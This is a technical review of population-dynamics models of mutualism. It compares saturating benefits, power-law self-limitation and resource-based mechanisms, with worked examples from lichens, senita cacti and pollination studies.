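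If at least one partner is obligate, the model can have both a stable equilibrium and an extinction threshold, as Graves and colleagues expected of real mutualists. With the illustrative parameters from *Rethinking the logistic approach for population dynamics of mutualistic interactions* (García-Algarra, Galeano and colleagues, 2013), two obligate species die out if they start at 20 each and settle at about 59 if they start at 30 each.

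### Other curves that level off

Wright's formula is one of several for saturating benefits. Graves and colleagues, modeling lichens, used an exponential curve, in which each additional partner closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap to the maximum. Fishman and Hadany (2010) modeled plants and pollinators with the densities of both species in the denominator, so members of each species share a limited supply of help. According to Hale and Valdovinos, this form arises in systems where both service providers, such as pollinators, and the things they serve, such as flowers, are scarce.

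García-Algarra and colleagues avoid fractions by letting the partner raise both the growth rate and the self-limitation of species 1. Rearranging gives a benefit of b1N2(1 − c1N1), where c1 is a constant. This benefit is linear in the partner's density but falls to zero as species 1 approaches a maximum density of 1/c1. The maximum must be higher than the carrying capacity K1. If it were lower, the bracket would be negative at K1 and the partner would harm species 1.

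The next table applies each form to the runaway example, with r = 1 and a = 0.01 for both species. The benefit starts at 0.012 per partner in every form except the S-shaped curve. Each form is set so that neither species can stay above 220, except the one with shared visits, which has no such fixed limit.

| Form | Benefit to species 1 | Density at which both settle | Joint equilibria of facultative partners |
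|---|---|---|---|
| Wright's curve | bN2/(1 + hN2) | 177 | one |
| Exponential | (b/h)(1 − e^(−hN2)) | 204 | one |
| Visits shared among recipients | bN2/(1 + hN1) | 177 | one |
| Ceiling shared by both densities | bN2/(1 + hN1 + hN2) | 145 | one |
| García-Algarra and colleagues | bN2(1 − N1/220) | 155 | one |
| S-shaped | 1.2N2²/(100² + N2²) | 195 | one or more |

The choice of curve moves the equilibrium by up to about 40 per cent, even though the curves mostly match in the benefit of a rare partner and in the upper limit. Predicting densities in the field would therefore require knowing the curve between its two ends. The choice among the first five curves does not affect whether the populations settle, because in all of them the zero-growth lines bend the same way and the argument for a single crossing applies.

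García-Algarra and colleagues recommend their version because the fraction in Type II models makes them hard to analyse. The advantage is slight for two species, because their version also gives a fraction for the joint equilibrium and both models reduce to a quadratic equation. The difficulty matters more for communities of dozens of species, which they also simulate.

The S-shaped curve differs in having a stretch where each additional partner adds more benefit than the last. Kang and colleagues used a squared term of this kind to describe how the fungus garden of leaf-cutting ants benefits from the ants. A few ants help very little, a moderate number help a lot, and beyond that the benefit levels off. The total is still bounded, so runaway growth remains impossible, but G now bends upwards in places and can cross the diagonal several times.

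For example, let two facultative species have r = 1 and a = 0.01 as before, and let the benefit be 10N²/(360,000 + N²), which reaches half its ceiling of 10 per year at 600 partners. The growth rate is zero at three densities. The benefit is 1 at 200 partners, 2 at 300, and 5 at 600, and each time it exactly offsets the amount by which crowding exceeds r. The equilibria at 200 and 600 are stable, and the one at 300 is not. If both species start at 290, they fall to 200, and if they start at 310, they rise to 600. Hale and Valdovinos call this bistable coexistence. Both species survive if they start below the threshold, but they settle at a third of the density they could sustain.

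The unstable equilibrium's position between the two stable ones does not depend on the particular numbers used here. Mian, Billiard and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism*, prove that when both species limit their own growth at all densities, stable equilibria and saddle points alternate along the zero-growth lines. (A saddle point attracts the populations from some directions and repels them in others, like the equilibrium at 300.) The other conditions are mild, chiefly that each species has a single unbroken zero-growth line and that the two lines cross instead of just touching. The result does not depend on a particular formula for the benefit. An ecologist who finds a mutualism with two stable states can therefore infer a threshold between them.

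### What holds across the models

Hale and Valdovinos compared two-species models that differed in their formulas, the kinds of benefit they described and the organisms that inspired them. In most of the models, the two species coexisted stably at higher densities than either reaches alone. It made little difference whether the benefit levelled off with the partner's density, the recipient's own density or both, or whether one or both partners had a saturating benefit. The strength of the interaction did not affect stability for facultative partners.

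This broad agreement is limited evidence for the theory because it comes partly from shared mathematics. Any benefit that rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling gives the single crossing, so every model with such a curve was bound to agree. According to Johnson and Amarasekare (2013), most earlier models also assume that competition for background resources, unrelated to the mutualism, limits growth. The term aN represents this competition. Hale and Valdovinos acknowledge that there are not yet enough field studies to test the predictions, so the agreement shows that the theory is consistent, but only observations can show whether it is true.

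Their survey also identifies a way in which saturation can fail. The boundedness proof assumes that the partner's help is added to the growth rate. Some partners reduce crowding instead. Birds that carry seeds away from a parent tree, for instance, spare them from the seed-eaters that gather beneath it. Applied to self-limitation, a saturating benefit gives species 1 the bracket

r1 − (a1 − b1N2/(1 + h1N2))N1

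If b1/h1 is greater than a1, the inner bracket becomes negative when there are enough partners. Crowding then speeds up growth, and both populations can grow without bound even though the benefit per partner has levelled off. Hale and Valdovinos note that a further limit, such as the number of seeds that can germinate, prevents this.

Models in which both species always help each other and always limit themselves also cannot produce oscillations near an equilibrium. The off-diagonal entries of the Jacobian are both positive, so its eigenvalues are real and a disturbance fades without overshooting. Holland and DeAngelis (2010), in *A consumer–resource approach to the density-dependent population dynamics of mutualism*, consider this a weakness because models with saturating benefits alone predict little fluctuation, while real mutualists fluctuate. Hale and Valdovinos are less concerned, because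 weather and other outside causes can make populations fluctuate, so the equations for the mutualism need not produce the fluctuations.

Holland and DeAngelis modelled two species that each consume a resource the other supplies. The benefit to each species saturates, and each loses some growth by supplying its own resource, a loss that rises with the number of partners. For every combination of facultative and obligate partners, they found a stable equilibrium at which both species coexist at higher densities than they would reach alone. In one of their facultative examples, each species reaches a density of 30 by itself and about 70 with its partner.

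The costs create further equilibria. The same example has six, including the one with neither species present, and three are stable: the joint equilibrium, and each species living alone at 30. A few individuals of one species that arrive among 30 of the other cannot establish themselves, because the many consumers take more from each of them than they give back. Holland and DeAngelis call this overexploitation, and it requires one species to be rare and the other abundant. Most starting densities still lead to the joint equilibrium. Holland and DeAngelis also doubt some of the extreme predictions, remarking that more fruit-eating animals are unlikely ever to drive a plant population extinct.

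### A smaller gain from the partner

Saturation stabilizes the mutualism, but partners help each other less. At b = 0.005, where the linear model is already stable, each species gains 100 individuals from its partner without saturation and 28 with h = 0.01. The next table keeps b at 0.012 and varies h.

| Saturation constant h | Ceiling of the benefit, per year | Upper limit on density | Density at which both settle |
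|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | runaway |
| 0.0001 | 120 | 12,100 | 2,500 |
| 0.001 | 12 | 1,300 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 220 | 177 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 112 | 111 |

With h = 0.1, the partner species adds only 11 individuals to a population that would number 100 alone. Any h above zero stops runaway growth, but a very small h allows densities that may be no more believable than infinite ones. A partner that multiplies a population by 25, as in the second row, would be remarkable. With h = 0.0001, the benefit reaches half its maximum only at 10,000 partners, a hundred times the carrying capacity, so over most of the range the populations behave as if the benefit were linear. Proving that the model is bounded therefore tells us little about a particular mutualism until someone has measured where its benefits level off.

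Ecologists need not measure h very precisely if saturation sets in near the densities at which the species live. In the example, halving h from 0.01 to 0.005 raises both populations from 177 to 228, so an error of that size in h would change the predicted populations by only about 30 per cent.

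## How stronger self-limitation bounds growth without saturating benefits

In the linear model, the benefit to a population rises linearly with its partner's density, and self-limitation rises linearly with its own density. Saturation makes the benefit level off. Runaway growth can also stop while the benefit stays linear, if self-limitation rises faster than linearly, so that each additional individual slows the others' growth more than the last one did.

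### Self-limitation as a power of density

The logistic equation subtracts aN from the per-capita growth rate. The θ-logistic equation subtracts a power of N instead:

dN/dt = N(r − aN^θ)

The exponent θ sets the shape of self-limitation, and θ = 1 gives the logistic equation. According to *The Global Stability of Coexisting Equilibria for Three Models of Mutualism* (Georgescu, Zhang and Maxin, 2016), Richards proposed an equation of this kind in 1959 to better fit the growth of certain populations. Others have since used it to predict the severity of disease outbreaks.

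A population without a partner stops growing at K = (r/a)^(1/θ). To compare values of θ, the examples below keep r = 1 and K = 100, so the self-limitation term is (N/100)^θ. The next table shows how much crowding reduces the per-capita growth rate.

| Density N | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 200 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 |
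| 1,000 | 3.16 | 10 | 100 |

With θ = 2, individuals hardly affect one another while they are few, but crowding becomes severe above K. Trees that grow freely until their crowns meet might behave like this. With θ = 0.5, crowding does most of its harm while the population is still small, for example because the first arrivals take the few good nest sites, and each later arrival adds less harm than the one before.

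### Linear benefits with θ above 1

Now add a partner with a linear benefit:

dN1/dt = N1(r1 − a1N1^θ1 + b1N2)

and likewise for species 2. Take b = 0.012 for both species, which gave runaway growth in the linear model, and set θ = 2. Two identical species settle where

1 − 0.0001N² + 0.012N = 0

which rearranges to N² − 120N − 10,000 = 0, the same equation as in the saturating model with h = 0.01. Both species again settle at about 177.

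The two models agree because of how the fraction in the saturating model clears. Multiplying the self-limitation part, 1 − 0.01N, by 1 + 0.01N gives 1 − 0.0001N², which is the θ = 2 term. The models agree only when h equals 1/K and the two species are identical.

Georgescu and colleagues prove that, however large the benefit coefficients, two facultative partners with the same self-limitation exponent θ have exactly one joint equilibrium if θ is above 1, and that the populations approach it from any positive starting densities. They explain this by comparing the orders of two terms in the equation for dN1/dt. The benefit term b1N1N2 is of order 2 and self-limitation is of order θ + 1, so self-limitation exceeds the benefit at high densities whenever θ is above 1.

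The zero-growth lines lead to the same conclusion. For species 1 the line is

N1 = ((r1 + b1N2)/a1)^(1/θ1)

If θ1 is above 1, the exponent 1/θ1 is below 1, so each additional partner moves the zero-growth line by less than the one before. The line therefore bends as it does with a saturating benefit, but it has no upper limit.

When self-limitation is stronger, a linear benefit can sustain even two obligate partners, which cannot stably coexist in the linear model whatever its coefficients. With r = −0.2, a = 0.0001, θ = 2 and b = 0.012 for both species, the equilibrium condition becomes N² − 120N + 2,000 = 0, which has solutions 20 and 100. If both species start below 20, they die out, and if both start above 20, they settle at 100.

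A value of θ only slightly above 1 keeps populations finite, but they can still grow unrealistically large, as they can with a very small saturation constant. With b = 0.012, identical partners settle at 139 for θ = 3, 254 for θ = 1.5, about 1,200 for θ = 1.1 and about eight billion for θ = 1.01.

### Linear benefits with θ below 1

If θ is below 1, the zero-growth lines bend the other way and can cross twice. Take θ = 0.5 and a weak benefit, b = 0.002. Identical partners are at equilibrium when

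1 − (N/100)^0.5 + 0.002N = 0

Substituting u = √(N/100) turns this into 0.2u² − u + 1 = 0. The solutions are u = 1.38 and u = 3.62, which give equilibria at N = 191 and N = 1,309. At 191 the eigenvalues are about −0.3 and −1.1, so the equilibrium is stable. At 1,309 they are about +0.8 and −4.4, so it is a saddle point.

Both species settle at a density of 191 if they start below 1,309, but grow without bound if they start above it. From 2,000 each, both densities become infinite in about ten months. In the linear model with the same benefit, both species settle at 125 from any positive starting densities.

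Raising b brings the two equilibria together. They meet at a density of 400 when b reaches 0.0025, and any larger b gives runaway growth from any starting density. The largest b that permits a stable equilibrium falls with θ, from 0.01 in the linear model to 0.007 at θ = 0.9, 0.0025 at θ = 0.5 and 0.001 at θ = 0.25.

The possible outcomes for two facultative partners with the same exponent come to six:

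| Exponent θ | Benefit | Joint equilibria | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (density has no effect on own growth) | any | none | runaway growth |
| between 0 and 1 | strong | none | runaway growth |
| between 0 and 1 | weak | two, the lower one stable | settles from low densities, runs away from high ones |
| 1 | b1b2 at or above a1a2 | none | runaway growth |
| 1 | b1b2 below a1a2 | one, stable | settles from any start |
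| above 1 | any | one, stable | settles from any start |

Species with θ below 1 also gain more from a partner, if a stable equilibrium exists. With b = 0.002, each species gains 91 individuals for θ = 0.5, 25 for θ = 1 and about 10 for θ = 2. When θ is low, each additional individual above K reduces per-capita growth only slightly, so a small benefit supports many of them. The same weak self-limitation allows runaway growth from high densities.

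### Comparing the exponents of benefit and self-limitation

Benefits can also follow a power of density. Suppose the benefit to species 1 grows as N2^q1 and the benefit to species 2 as N1^q2:

dN1/dt = N1(r1 − a1N1^θ1 + b1N2^q1)

dN2/dt = N2(r2 − a2N2^θ2 + b2N1^q2)

Growth is bounded from every starting point if

q1q2 < θ1θ2

This rule is the report's own derivation, adapted from a method that Maxin, Georgescu and colleagues (2017) used for a broad class of facultative mutualisms in *Global stability of the coexistence equilibrium*. They look for a fixed ratio between the two densities at which both species would decline if numerous. The derivation below uses a power of one density instead of a fixed ratio.

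Draw a box in the phase plane that contains all pairs with N1 up to L and N2 up to L^s, where L is a large number and s is still to be chosen. On the right-hand edge, N1 equals L and species 1 has at most L^s partners. Its per-capita growth rate is therefore no more than

r1 − a1L^θ1 + b1L^(sq1)

When L is large, the higher power decides the sign, so species 1 shrinks if sq1 is below θ1. On the top edge, N2 equals L^s, and the growth rate of species 2 is at most

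r2 − a2L^(sθ2) + b2L^q2

so species 2 shrinks if q2 is below sθ2. Both conditions hold if s lies between q2/θ2 and θ1/q1. Such an s exists exactly when q1q2 is below θ1θ2. Every sufficiently large box is then a trap, because populations on its edge can only move inwards. Any starting point lies inside some such box, and the populations drift inwards through smaller boxes until they reach one whose size does not depend on where they started.

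If q1q2 is greater than θ1θ2, the inequalities reverse, and for some s both species keep growing whenever N1 is above L and N2 is above L^s. Populations that start at high enough densities therefore grow without bound, although those that start low may settle, like the pair at 191.

If the two products are equal, the powers cancel at high densities and the coefficients decide. Growth is bounded if

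(b1/a1)^θ2 × (b2/a2)^q1 < 1

With all four exponents equal to 1, this is the threshold of the linear model, b1b2 < a1a2.

A saturating benefit has q = 0 because it stops growing with the partner's density. If either benefit saturates, q1q2 is zero and growth is bounded for any positive θ1 and θ2, which is why May needed only one of the two benefits to saturate.

A ceiling is more than the rule requires. Let self-limitation be logistic, with r = 1 and a = 0.01, and let the benefit be 0.12 times the square root of the partner's density. It comes to 1.2 per year with 100 partners and 12 per year with 10,000, and it has no maximum. Here q1q2 = 0.25 and θ1θ2 = 1, and the pair settles at about 312 each. Diminishing returns are therefore enough, provided that they diminish as fast as some power of density below 1. (A square root exaggerates the help of the first few partners, so the formula suits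 high densities better than low ones.)

Growth can stay bounded even when benefits increase more than proportionally with partner density. With q = 1.5 and θ = 2 for both species, each additional partner helps more than the one before, but growth is bounded because q² = 2.25 is less than θ² = 4.

Because the condition depends on the product θ1θ2, strong self-limitation in one species can make up for weak self-limitation in the other only up to a point. With b = 0.012 and a linear benefit for both species, and θ1 = 2, the populations settle at about 760 and 4,750 if θ2 = 0.6, which makes the product 1.2. If θ2 = 0.4, the product is 0.8, and both populations grow without bound.

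### Partners that ease crowding

So far, a partner has added something to the growth rate. Another family of models lets a partner change the density at which growth stops. Wolin and Lawlor proposed one in 1984:

dN1/dt = r1N1(1 − N1/(K1 + m1N2))

Species 1 stops growing at K1 + m1N2, so each individual of species 2 raises this density by m1. The zero-growth line is therefore straight, and it is the same as in the linear model with m1 = b1/a1, so the two models have the same joint equilibrium. Maxin and colleagues confirm that this equilibrium exists only if m1m2 is below 1. The populations then approach it from any starting point, but if m1m2 is above 1, both grow without bound.

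But growth is slower than in the linear model, because the bracket can never exceed 1. With r = 1, K = 100 and m = 1.2 for both species, the per-capita growth rate falls towards 1 − 1/1.2, about 0.17 per year, and the populations eventually double roughly every four years. The matching linear pair, with b = 0.012, grows to infinity in finite time, so May's word "exponential" fits Wolin and Lawlor's runaway pairs better than the linear ones.

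Higher powers of N1 also bound growth in this model. Georgescu and colleagues replace N1/(K1 + m1N2) with N1^θ/(K1^θ + m1N2) and find a single, globally stable equilibrium for any θ above 1, whatever the values of m1 and m2. Maxin and colleagues also raise N2 to a power of its own. In their version, both populations stay bounded if neither species' benefit exponent exceeds its self-limitation exponent and at least one is smaller. If the exponents are equal in both species, the outcome depends on the coefficients. This is the closest published result to the rule for q and θ, which also covers pairs in which one species' benefit exponent is larger than its self-limitation exponent.

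A partner that only eases crowding does not help a rare species, because a rare species is not crowded. In Wolin and Lawlor's model, a species with only a few individuals grows at rate r1 regardless of how many partners it has, so partners cannot rescue it if r1 is negative. The same problem arises for animals that decline below a critical density because they cannot find mates. Maxin and colleagues show that a partner removes this threshold only if it makes the growth rate of the first few individuals positive. In one of their examples, the partner slows the decline but does not reverse it, so small populations still die out. In another, enough partners reverse the decline, and the two species can reach a joint equilibrium from any starting densities.

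Dean's 1983 model also raises the stopping density, but only up to a maximum M:

dN1/dt = r1N1(1 − N1/k1), where k1 = M(1 − e^(−(dN2 + C)/M))

The constant d measures how much each partner helps, and C sets the stopping density when there are no partners. Facultative partners have positive C. Their stopping densities never exceed M, so their populations stay bounded.

Dean meant the model to cover obligate partners too, with a negative C, but Graves and colleagues found that the equation breaks down there because it divides by the stopping density k1, which passes through zero when N2 = −C/d. Suppose M = 200, d = 1, C = −40 and r1 = 1, and consider ten individuals of species 1. With 41 partners, k1 is about 1 and the population declines at a per-capita rate of about 9 per year. With 39 partners, k1 is about −1 and the population grows at a per-capita rate of about 11 per year. Losing two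 partners therefore makes a declining population grow, the opposite of what should happen in an obligate mutualism. Graves and colleagues note that Dean's diagrams are ecologically correct, but that his equations do not produce them when a partner is obligate.

García-Algarra and colleagues describe a related fault, which ecologists call Levins' paradox, in the textbook logistic equation, rN(1 − N/K). When r is negative, the crowding term adds to growth, as it does in the textbook mutualism equations. With r = −0.2 and K = 100, a population of 150 gains (−30) × (−0.5) = 15 individuals a year and never stops growing.

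Graves and colleagues fixed Dean's model by moving the saturation from the stopping density to the growth rate. This gives the exponential curve from the previous section, which keeps both densities bounded. The equation never divides by a quantity that can reach zero, so it works for both obligate and facultative partners. Georgescu and colleagues later proved that facultative partners in this model reach the same equilibrium from any positive starting densities. Graves and colleagues also had a biological reason for the change, because the fungus in a lichen seems to speed up the metabolism of its photosynthetic partner, the cyanobacterium *Nostoc*. More than 20 per cent of *Nostoc* cells become nitrogen-fixing inside the lichen, compared with fewer than 10 per cent in free-living colonies short of nitrogen.

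In the model of García-Algarra and colleagues, the partner raises both the growth rate and self-limitation, so species 1 stops growing at

N1 = (r1 + b1N2)/(a1 + c1b1N2)

For a facultative species, this is a weighted average of K1 and the maximum density 1/c1, with weights a1 and c1b1N2. The species stops growing near K1 when it has few partners and near 1/c1 when it has many. Growth is bounded because each partner that speeds up growth also makes crowding worse. If c1 and c2 are both zero, the model becomes linear again and the populations can grow without limit.

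| Model | What each partner does | When both populations stay bounded |
|---|---|---|
| Linear benefit with self-limitation aN^θ | adds b to the growth rate | for any b if θ1θ2 is above 1 |
| Wolin and Lawlor | raises the stopping density by m | if m1m2 is below 1 |
| The same with a power θ, as in Georgescu and colleagues | raises K^θ by m | always, if θ is above 1 |
| Dean | raises the stopping density towards a maximum | always, but the equation fails for obligate partners |
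| Graves and colleagues | raises the growth rate towards a maximum | always |
| García-Algarra and colleagues | raises the growth rate and self-limitation together | always, if c1 and c2 are above zero |

### Was the linear benefit wrongly blamed?

Georgescu and colleagues conclude that higher-order self-limitation "cures the shortcomings of Lotka-Volterra mutualisms" even when the benefit stays linear. If they are right, runaway growth is due as much to the model's linear self-limitation as to its linear benefit, which ecologists have usually blamed.

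This is mathematically correct. Whether growth runs away depends on how the two exponents compare, and a modeller can change either one, so May's requirement that at least one benefit saturate is stricter than necessary. Mian and colleagues name saturation among the mechanisms that older models overlook, but one of their own models bounds growth without it. Its benefits are linear, and self-limitation grows as the square of density in one species and as the fourth power in the other. Both species persist at finite densities if they start high enough, and both die out if they start too low. The rule for q and θ predicts that growth is bounded, because 1 × 1 is less than 2 × 4.

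Whether higher-order self-limitation explains real mutualisms is much less clear. The explanation requires the product of the two partners' θ values to be above 1. Maxin and colleagues report that per-capita growth commonly changes nonlinearly with density, and that convex curves, which fall steeply at first and then flatten out, are more common than concave ones. Convex curves have θ below 1. For a pair of such species, replacing the logistic term with a realistic one makes a linear benefit more likely to cause unbounded growth. A pair with θ = 0.5 and b = 0.012 grows without bound from any starting point. If the benefit saturates with h = 0.01, the same pair settles at about 380.

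Saturation is the more reliable remedy because it bounds growth for every positive θ, whereas a higher θ helps only if it outweighs the growth of the benefit. Convex curves are common across species, but that is weak evidence about mutualists. A species kept in check by steeply rising death rates could have θ well above 1, and the linear benefit may then be a tolerable approximation.

Field experiments could distinguish the two explanations even when they predict the same density. The pair with θ = 2 and a linear benefit and the pair with logistic self-limitation and a saturating benefit both settle at 177. If an ecologist removes the partner, the remaining species initially declines at 2.1 per head per year in the first pair and at 0.8 in the second. Doubling the partner's density instead raises the per-capita growth rate by 2.1 in the first pair and by only 0.17 in the second.

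## Where the limits come from in real mutualisms

Saturating benefits and steep self-limitation both keep model populations finite. In nature, these limits must have physical causes. Maintaining a partner uses resources, and the supplies partners exchange run out.

### Costs that rise with the number of partners

Holland and colleagues treat net benefit as gross benefit minus cost, and let both terms depend on the partner's density. The gross benefit is always zero when the partner is absent, but the cost may not be. A plant that makes a fixed amount of nectar bears that cost whether or not any bees come, whereas a plant that refills its emptied flowers bears a higher cost as bees become more common.

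If the benefit levels off while the cost keeps rising, the net benefit has a peak. This may happen in plants that house ants. More ants keep more leaf-eating insects away until there are hardly any left to deter, but every additional ant still needs food. Suppose the benefit has b = 0.012 and h = 0.01, as in the saturating examples, and each partner costs 0.001 per year.

| Partners | Gross benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
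|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 250 | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| 600 | 1.03 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1,100 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.14 | 2.00 | −0.86 |

Above 1,100 partners, the interaction does more harm than good. Two identical species with r = 1, a = 0.01 and this net benefit settle at 158 each, compared with 177 when partners do no harm.

The balance also depends on the surroundings. Mycorrhizal fungi live on plant roots and trade soil nutrients for carbon. *Orienting the Interaction Compass* describes North American grasses that grow larger with these fungi in phosphorus-poor soil but not in nitrogen-poor soil, although the fungi can deliver both nutrients. A benefit coefficient for grass and fungus therefore holds only for the kind of soil it was measured in.

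### The senita cactus and its moth

A moth pollinates the senita cactus, and its larvae eat the cactus's seeds. Holland and colleagues worked out the benefits and losses to the cactus in detail. When a larva bores out of a fruit, the cactus drops the fruit, so the uneaten seeds are lost too. A fruit can feed only one larva, so each fruit that matures produces either one moth or cactus seeds, but not both.

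Let z be the number of moths per open flower. If moths choose flowers at random, some flowers get several visits and others none, and the share that gets pollen is 1 − e^(−4z). The share with a surviving larva is 1 − e^(−2z), which is smaller because many eggs and young larvae die. (The 4 and the 2 are values that Holland and colleagues use in their examples.) Moths pollinate the flowers in which they lay, so every infested flower also has pollen, and the share that yields intact seeds is

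(1 − e^(−4z)) − (1 − e^(−2z)) = e^(−2z) − e^(−4z)

| Moths per flower, z | Flowers with pollen | Flowers with a surviving larva | Flowers with intact seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 18% | 15% |
| 0.35 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 80% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 95% | 5% |

The cactus does best with about one moth for every three flowers, but the moth population grows past that ratio. Each infested fruit produces one adult, and moths die at rate 1, so their population levels off when 1 − e^(−2z) = z, where z is the number of moths per flower. This gives z = 0.80. With the paper's other values (20 flowers per plant, a 13 per cent chance that an intact fruit leads to a new cactus, a death rate of 0.1 and self-limitation of 0.001), the populations settle at about 321 cacti and 5,100 moths.

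Senita cacti also abort many pollinated flowers, often because they lack the water to ripen the fruit, and any eggs and larvae inside die. Suppose 30 per cent of flowers fail in this way. The moths then level off when 0.7(1 − e^(−2z)) = z, at z = 0.36, close to the best number for the cactus. A quarter of the remaining flowers yield intact seeds. That is 17.5 per cent of all flowers, compared with 16 per cent when the cactus aborts none, so the cactus produces more seeds by aborting some flowers. The cacti increase to about 355 and the moths fall to about 2,500. If the cacti aborted half of their flowers or more, the moths could not replace themselves and both species would die out.

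Real senita moths spread their eggs evenly among flowers rather than laying them at random, which is better for their offspring but worse for the cactus. At an average of two eggs per flower, random laying would leave about 14 per cent of flowers without an egg, while even laying leaves none. When Holland and colleagues put even laying into the model without fruit abortion, the moths multiplied until they destroyed all the fruit. The cactus went extinct, and then the moth did. Without abortion, the model had a stable equilibrium only if the moth death rate was exceptionally high. When fruit abortion caused 45 per cent of flowers to fail, a stable equilibrium appeared at the original death rate.

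The moth has no self-limitation term in these equations. The number of flowers limits the moth population instead, and crowding among the cacti limits the number of flowers.

Holland and colleagues hypothesize that mutualists whose costs rise with partner density, especially obligate ones, generally have ways to limit their partners. Senita and yucca plants both set little fruit even when they receive plenty of pollen. Some ant-plants limit their ants by offering little nesting space in hollow thorns. These cases are suggestive, but water shortage alone could explain fruit abortion, which might stabilize the mutualism only by accident.

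### Supplies that take time to replace

The senita moth runs short of fruit because a cactus makes only so many flowers. Revilla's *Numerical responses in resource-based mutualisms* shows that the same shortage produces the saturating formula. Take a plant with density N1 and an animal with density N2 that visits its flowers. Let F be the number of open flowers. Each plant opens α flowers a day, unvisited flowers wither at rate ω, and each animal uses up flowers at rate β:

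dF/dt = αN1 − ωF − βFN2

Flowers live for days and plants for years, so the number of flowers settles long before the number of plants has changed much. Setting dF/dt to zero gives

F = αN1/(ω + βN2)

The animals make βFN2 visits a day in total. Dividing by the number of plants gives the visits that each plant receives:

αβN2/(ω + βN2)

If each visit adds σ to the plant's per-capita growth rate, the benefit is bN2/(1 + hN2), with b = σαβ/ω and h = β/ω. This is Wright's curve, but Revilla derives it from the plant's side. The benefit levels off at σα, the value of a visit times the number of flowers a plant can open in a day.

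Suppose a plant opens 10 flowers a day, unvisited flowers wither at a rate of ω = 0.5 per day, and β = 0.005. Then h = 0.01, the value used in the earlier examples.

| Animals | Share of flowers they reach | Visits per plant per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 50% | 5 |
| 300 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 900 | 90% | 9 |

If a plant depends on the animal, its own growth rate r1 is negative. The derivation also shows that such a plant will die out, however many pollinators there are, unless σα exceeds |r1|.

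Each animal uses βF = αβN1/(ω + βN2) flowers a day, so its benefit rises in proportion to the number of plants and falls as more animals share the flowers. In Wright's derivation, the bee's benefit saturated and the plant got a share, but here it is the other way around. Which partner's benefit saturates depends on whether bee-hours or flowers are scarcer, and Revilla expects both to matter in pollination.

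In what Holland and DeAngelis call bi-directional mutualisms, such as those between plants and mycorrhizal fungi, each species feeds the other, and both get shares of this kind. Sharing alone does not stop growth. Revilla shows that if each species has a constant death rate and no other self-limitation, two large populations can keep growing exponentially, because doubling both leaves each individual's share unchanged. Something else has to limit them, such as a death rate that rises with density or consumers so numerous that they hinder food production.

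### A nutrient that both partners need

In the linear model, a pair of obligate mutualists either dies out or grows without bound. Cropp and Norbury (2019) argue that this problem arises because the textbook model represents the environment as a negative carrying capacity for each species. When they explicitly account for the resources each population uses, the equivalent of the textbook's impossible diagram has a sensible solution.

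A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can work. Let two obligate partners, X and Y, draw on one nutrient, and measure their densities so that X + Y = 1 when they have used it all. Growth requires both the partner's help and some of the remaining nutrient:

dX/dt = X(8Y(1 − X − Y) − 0.5)

and likewise for Y. The help is linear in Y and has no ceiling of its own. Yet there are two joint equilibria, at 0.07 and 0.43 for each species. If both start below 0.07, they die out. If they start equal and anywhere above it, they settle at 0.43. The equilibrium at 0.43 is stable because the nutrient that the partners share runs low as they multiply.

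Meacock and Mitri (2026) study a more realistic version in *Emergent competition resolves the paradox of stable microbial mutualisms*, a June preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. They model two bacteria, each of which cannot make one amino acid and secretes the one its partner needs. Both eat the same carbon source and live in a chemostat, a vessel with a steady inflow of fresh medium and an equal outflow.

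To compare this model with Lotka–Volterra, Meacock and Mitri do not assume that the chemicals settle quickly, as Revilla does. They calculate how the per-capita growth rate itself changes over time as the bacteria alter their surroundings:

d/dt(growth rate of species 1) = m1 + c11N1 + c12N2

At equilibrium the left side is zero, and the right side has the same form as the bracket in the Lotka–Volterra equations. The coefficient c12, which corresponds to the benefit coefficient b1, measures how quickly one unit of species 2 changes the growth rate of species 1 through everything species 2 consumes and secretes.

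They then raised the rate at which one strain makes the amino acid for the other. As production rose, the coefficients between the two strains went from positive to negative. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, higher production would mean a larger b and bring the pair closer to runaway growth. When production is low, the amino acids are scarce, and an additional partner mainly supplies more of them. When production is high, the amino acids are plentiful and carbon is scarce, so an additional partner mainly competes for carbon. The populations still grew larger as production rose, because m1 and m2, which correspond to the growth rates when rare, went from negative to positive. The equilibrium was stable at every production rate they tried.

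Two such strains are competitors by the sign of c12. But in a medium without amino acids, neither could live without the other, and no combination of production rates led one to drive out the other. Meacock and Mitri therefore call the pair mutualistic in terms of persistence but competitive in terms of stability. They found this pattern in simulations of the pair and of larger communities with random parameters. It depends on the partners sharing a limiting food, which is likely for two bacteria in a flask but much less likely for a bee and a flower.

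### Counting visits to flowers

Measurements of how benefit changes with partner density are rare. Morris, Vázquez and Chacoff (2010) made such measurements for three insect-pollinated plants in *Benefit and cost curves for typical pollination mutualisms*. They tied mesh bags over branches in bud, removed the bags when the flowers opened, counted the insects that visited each tagged flower, and then replaced the bags. Later they measured each flower's reproductive success.

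| Plant | Flowers (plants) | What they measured | Result as visits increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluebell, Alaska | 670 (9) | seeds per flower | rose and levelled off |
| Atamisque, a desert shrub, Argentina | 157 (5) | share of flowers that set fruit | peaked at 8 visits and fell sharply to zero after 10 |
| Grapefruit, Argentina | 190 (8) | pollen grains on the stigma, the surface that receives pollen | levelled off, or dipped slightly above about 8 visits |

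Morris and colleagues fitted ten formulas to each set of data and ranked them by fit, with a penalty for extra parameters. For bluebells, a simple saturating curve was clearly the best. For atamisque, the best formula had a peak and beat the simple saturating curve by 7.4 points; they treat a gap of more than 2 as meaningful. For grapefruit, a saturating curve and one with a peak tied. These two curves differ at high numbers of visits, which few grapefruit flowers had received.

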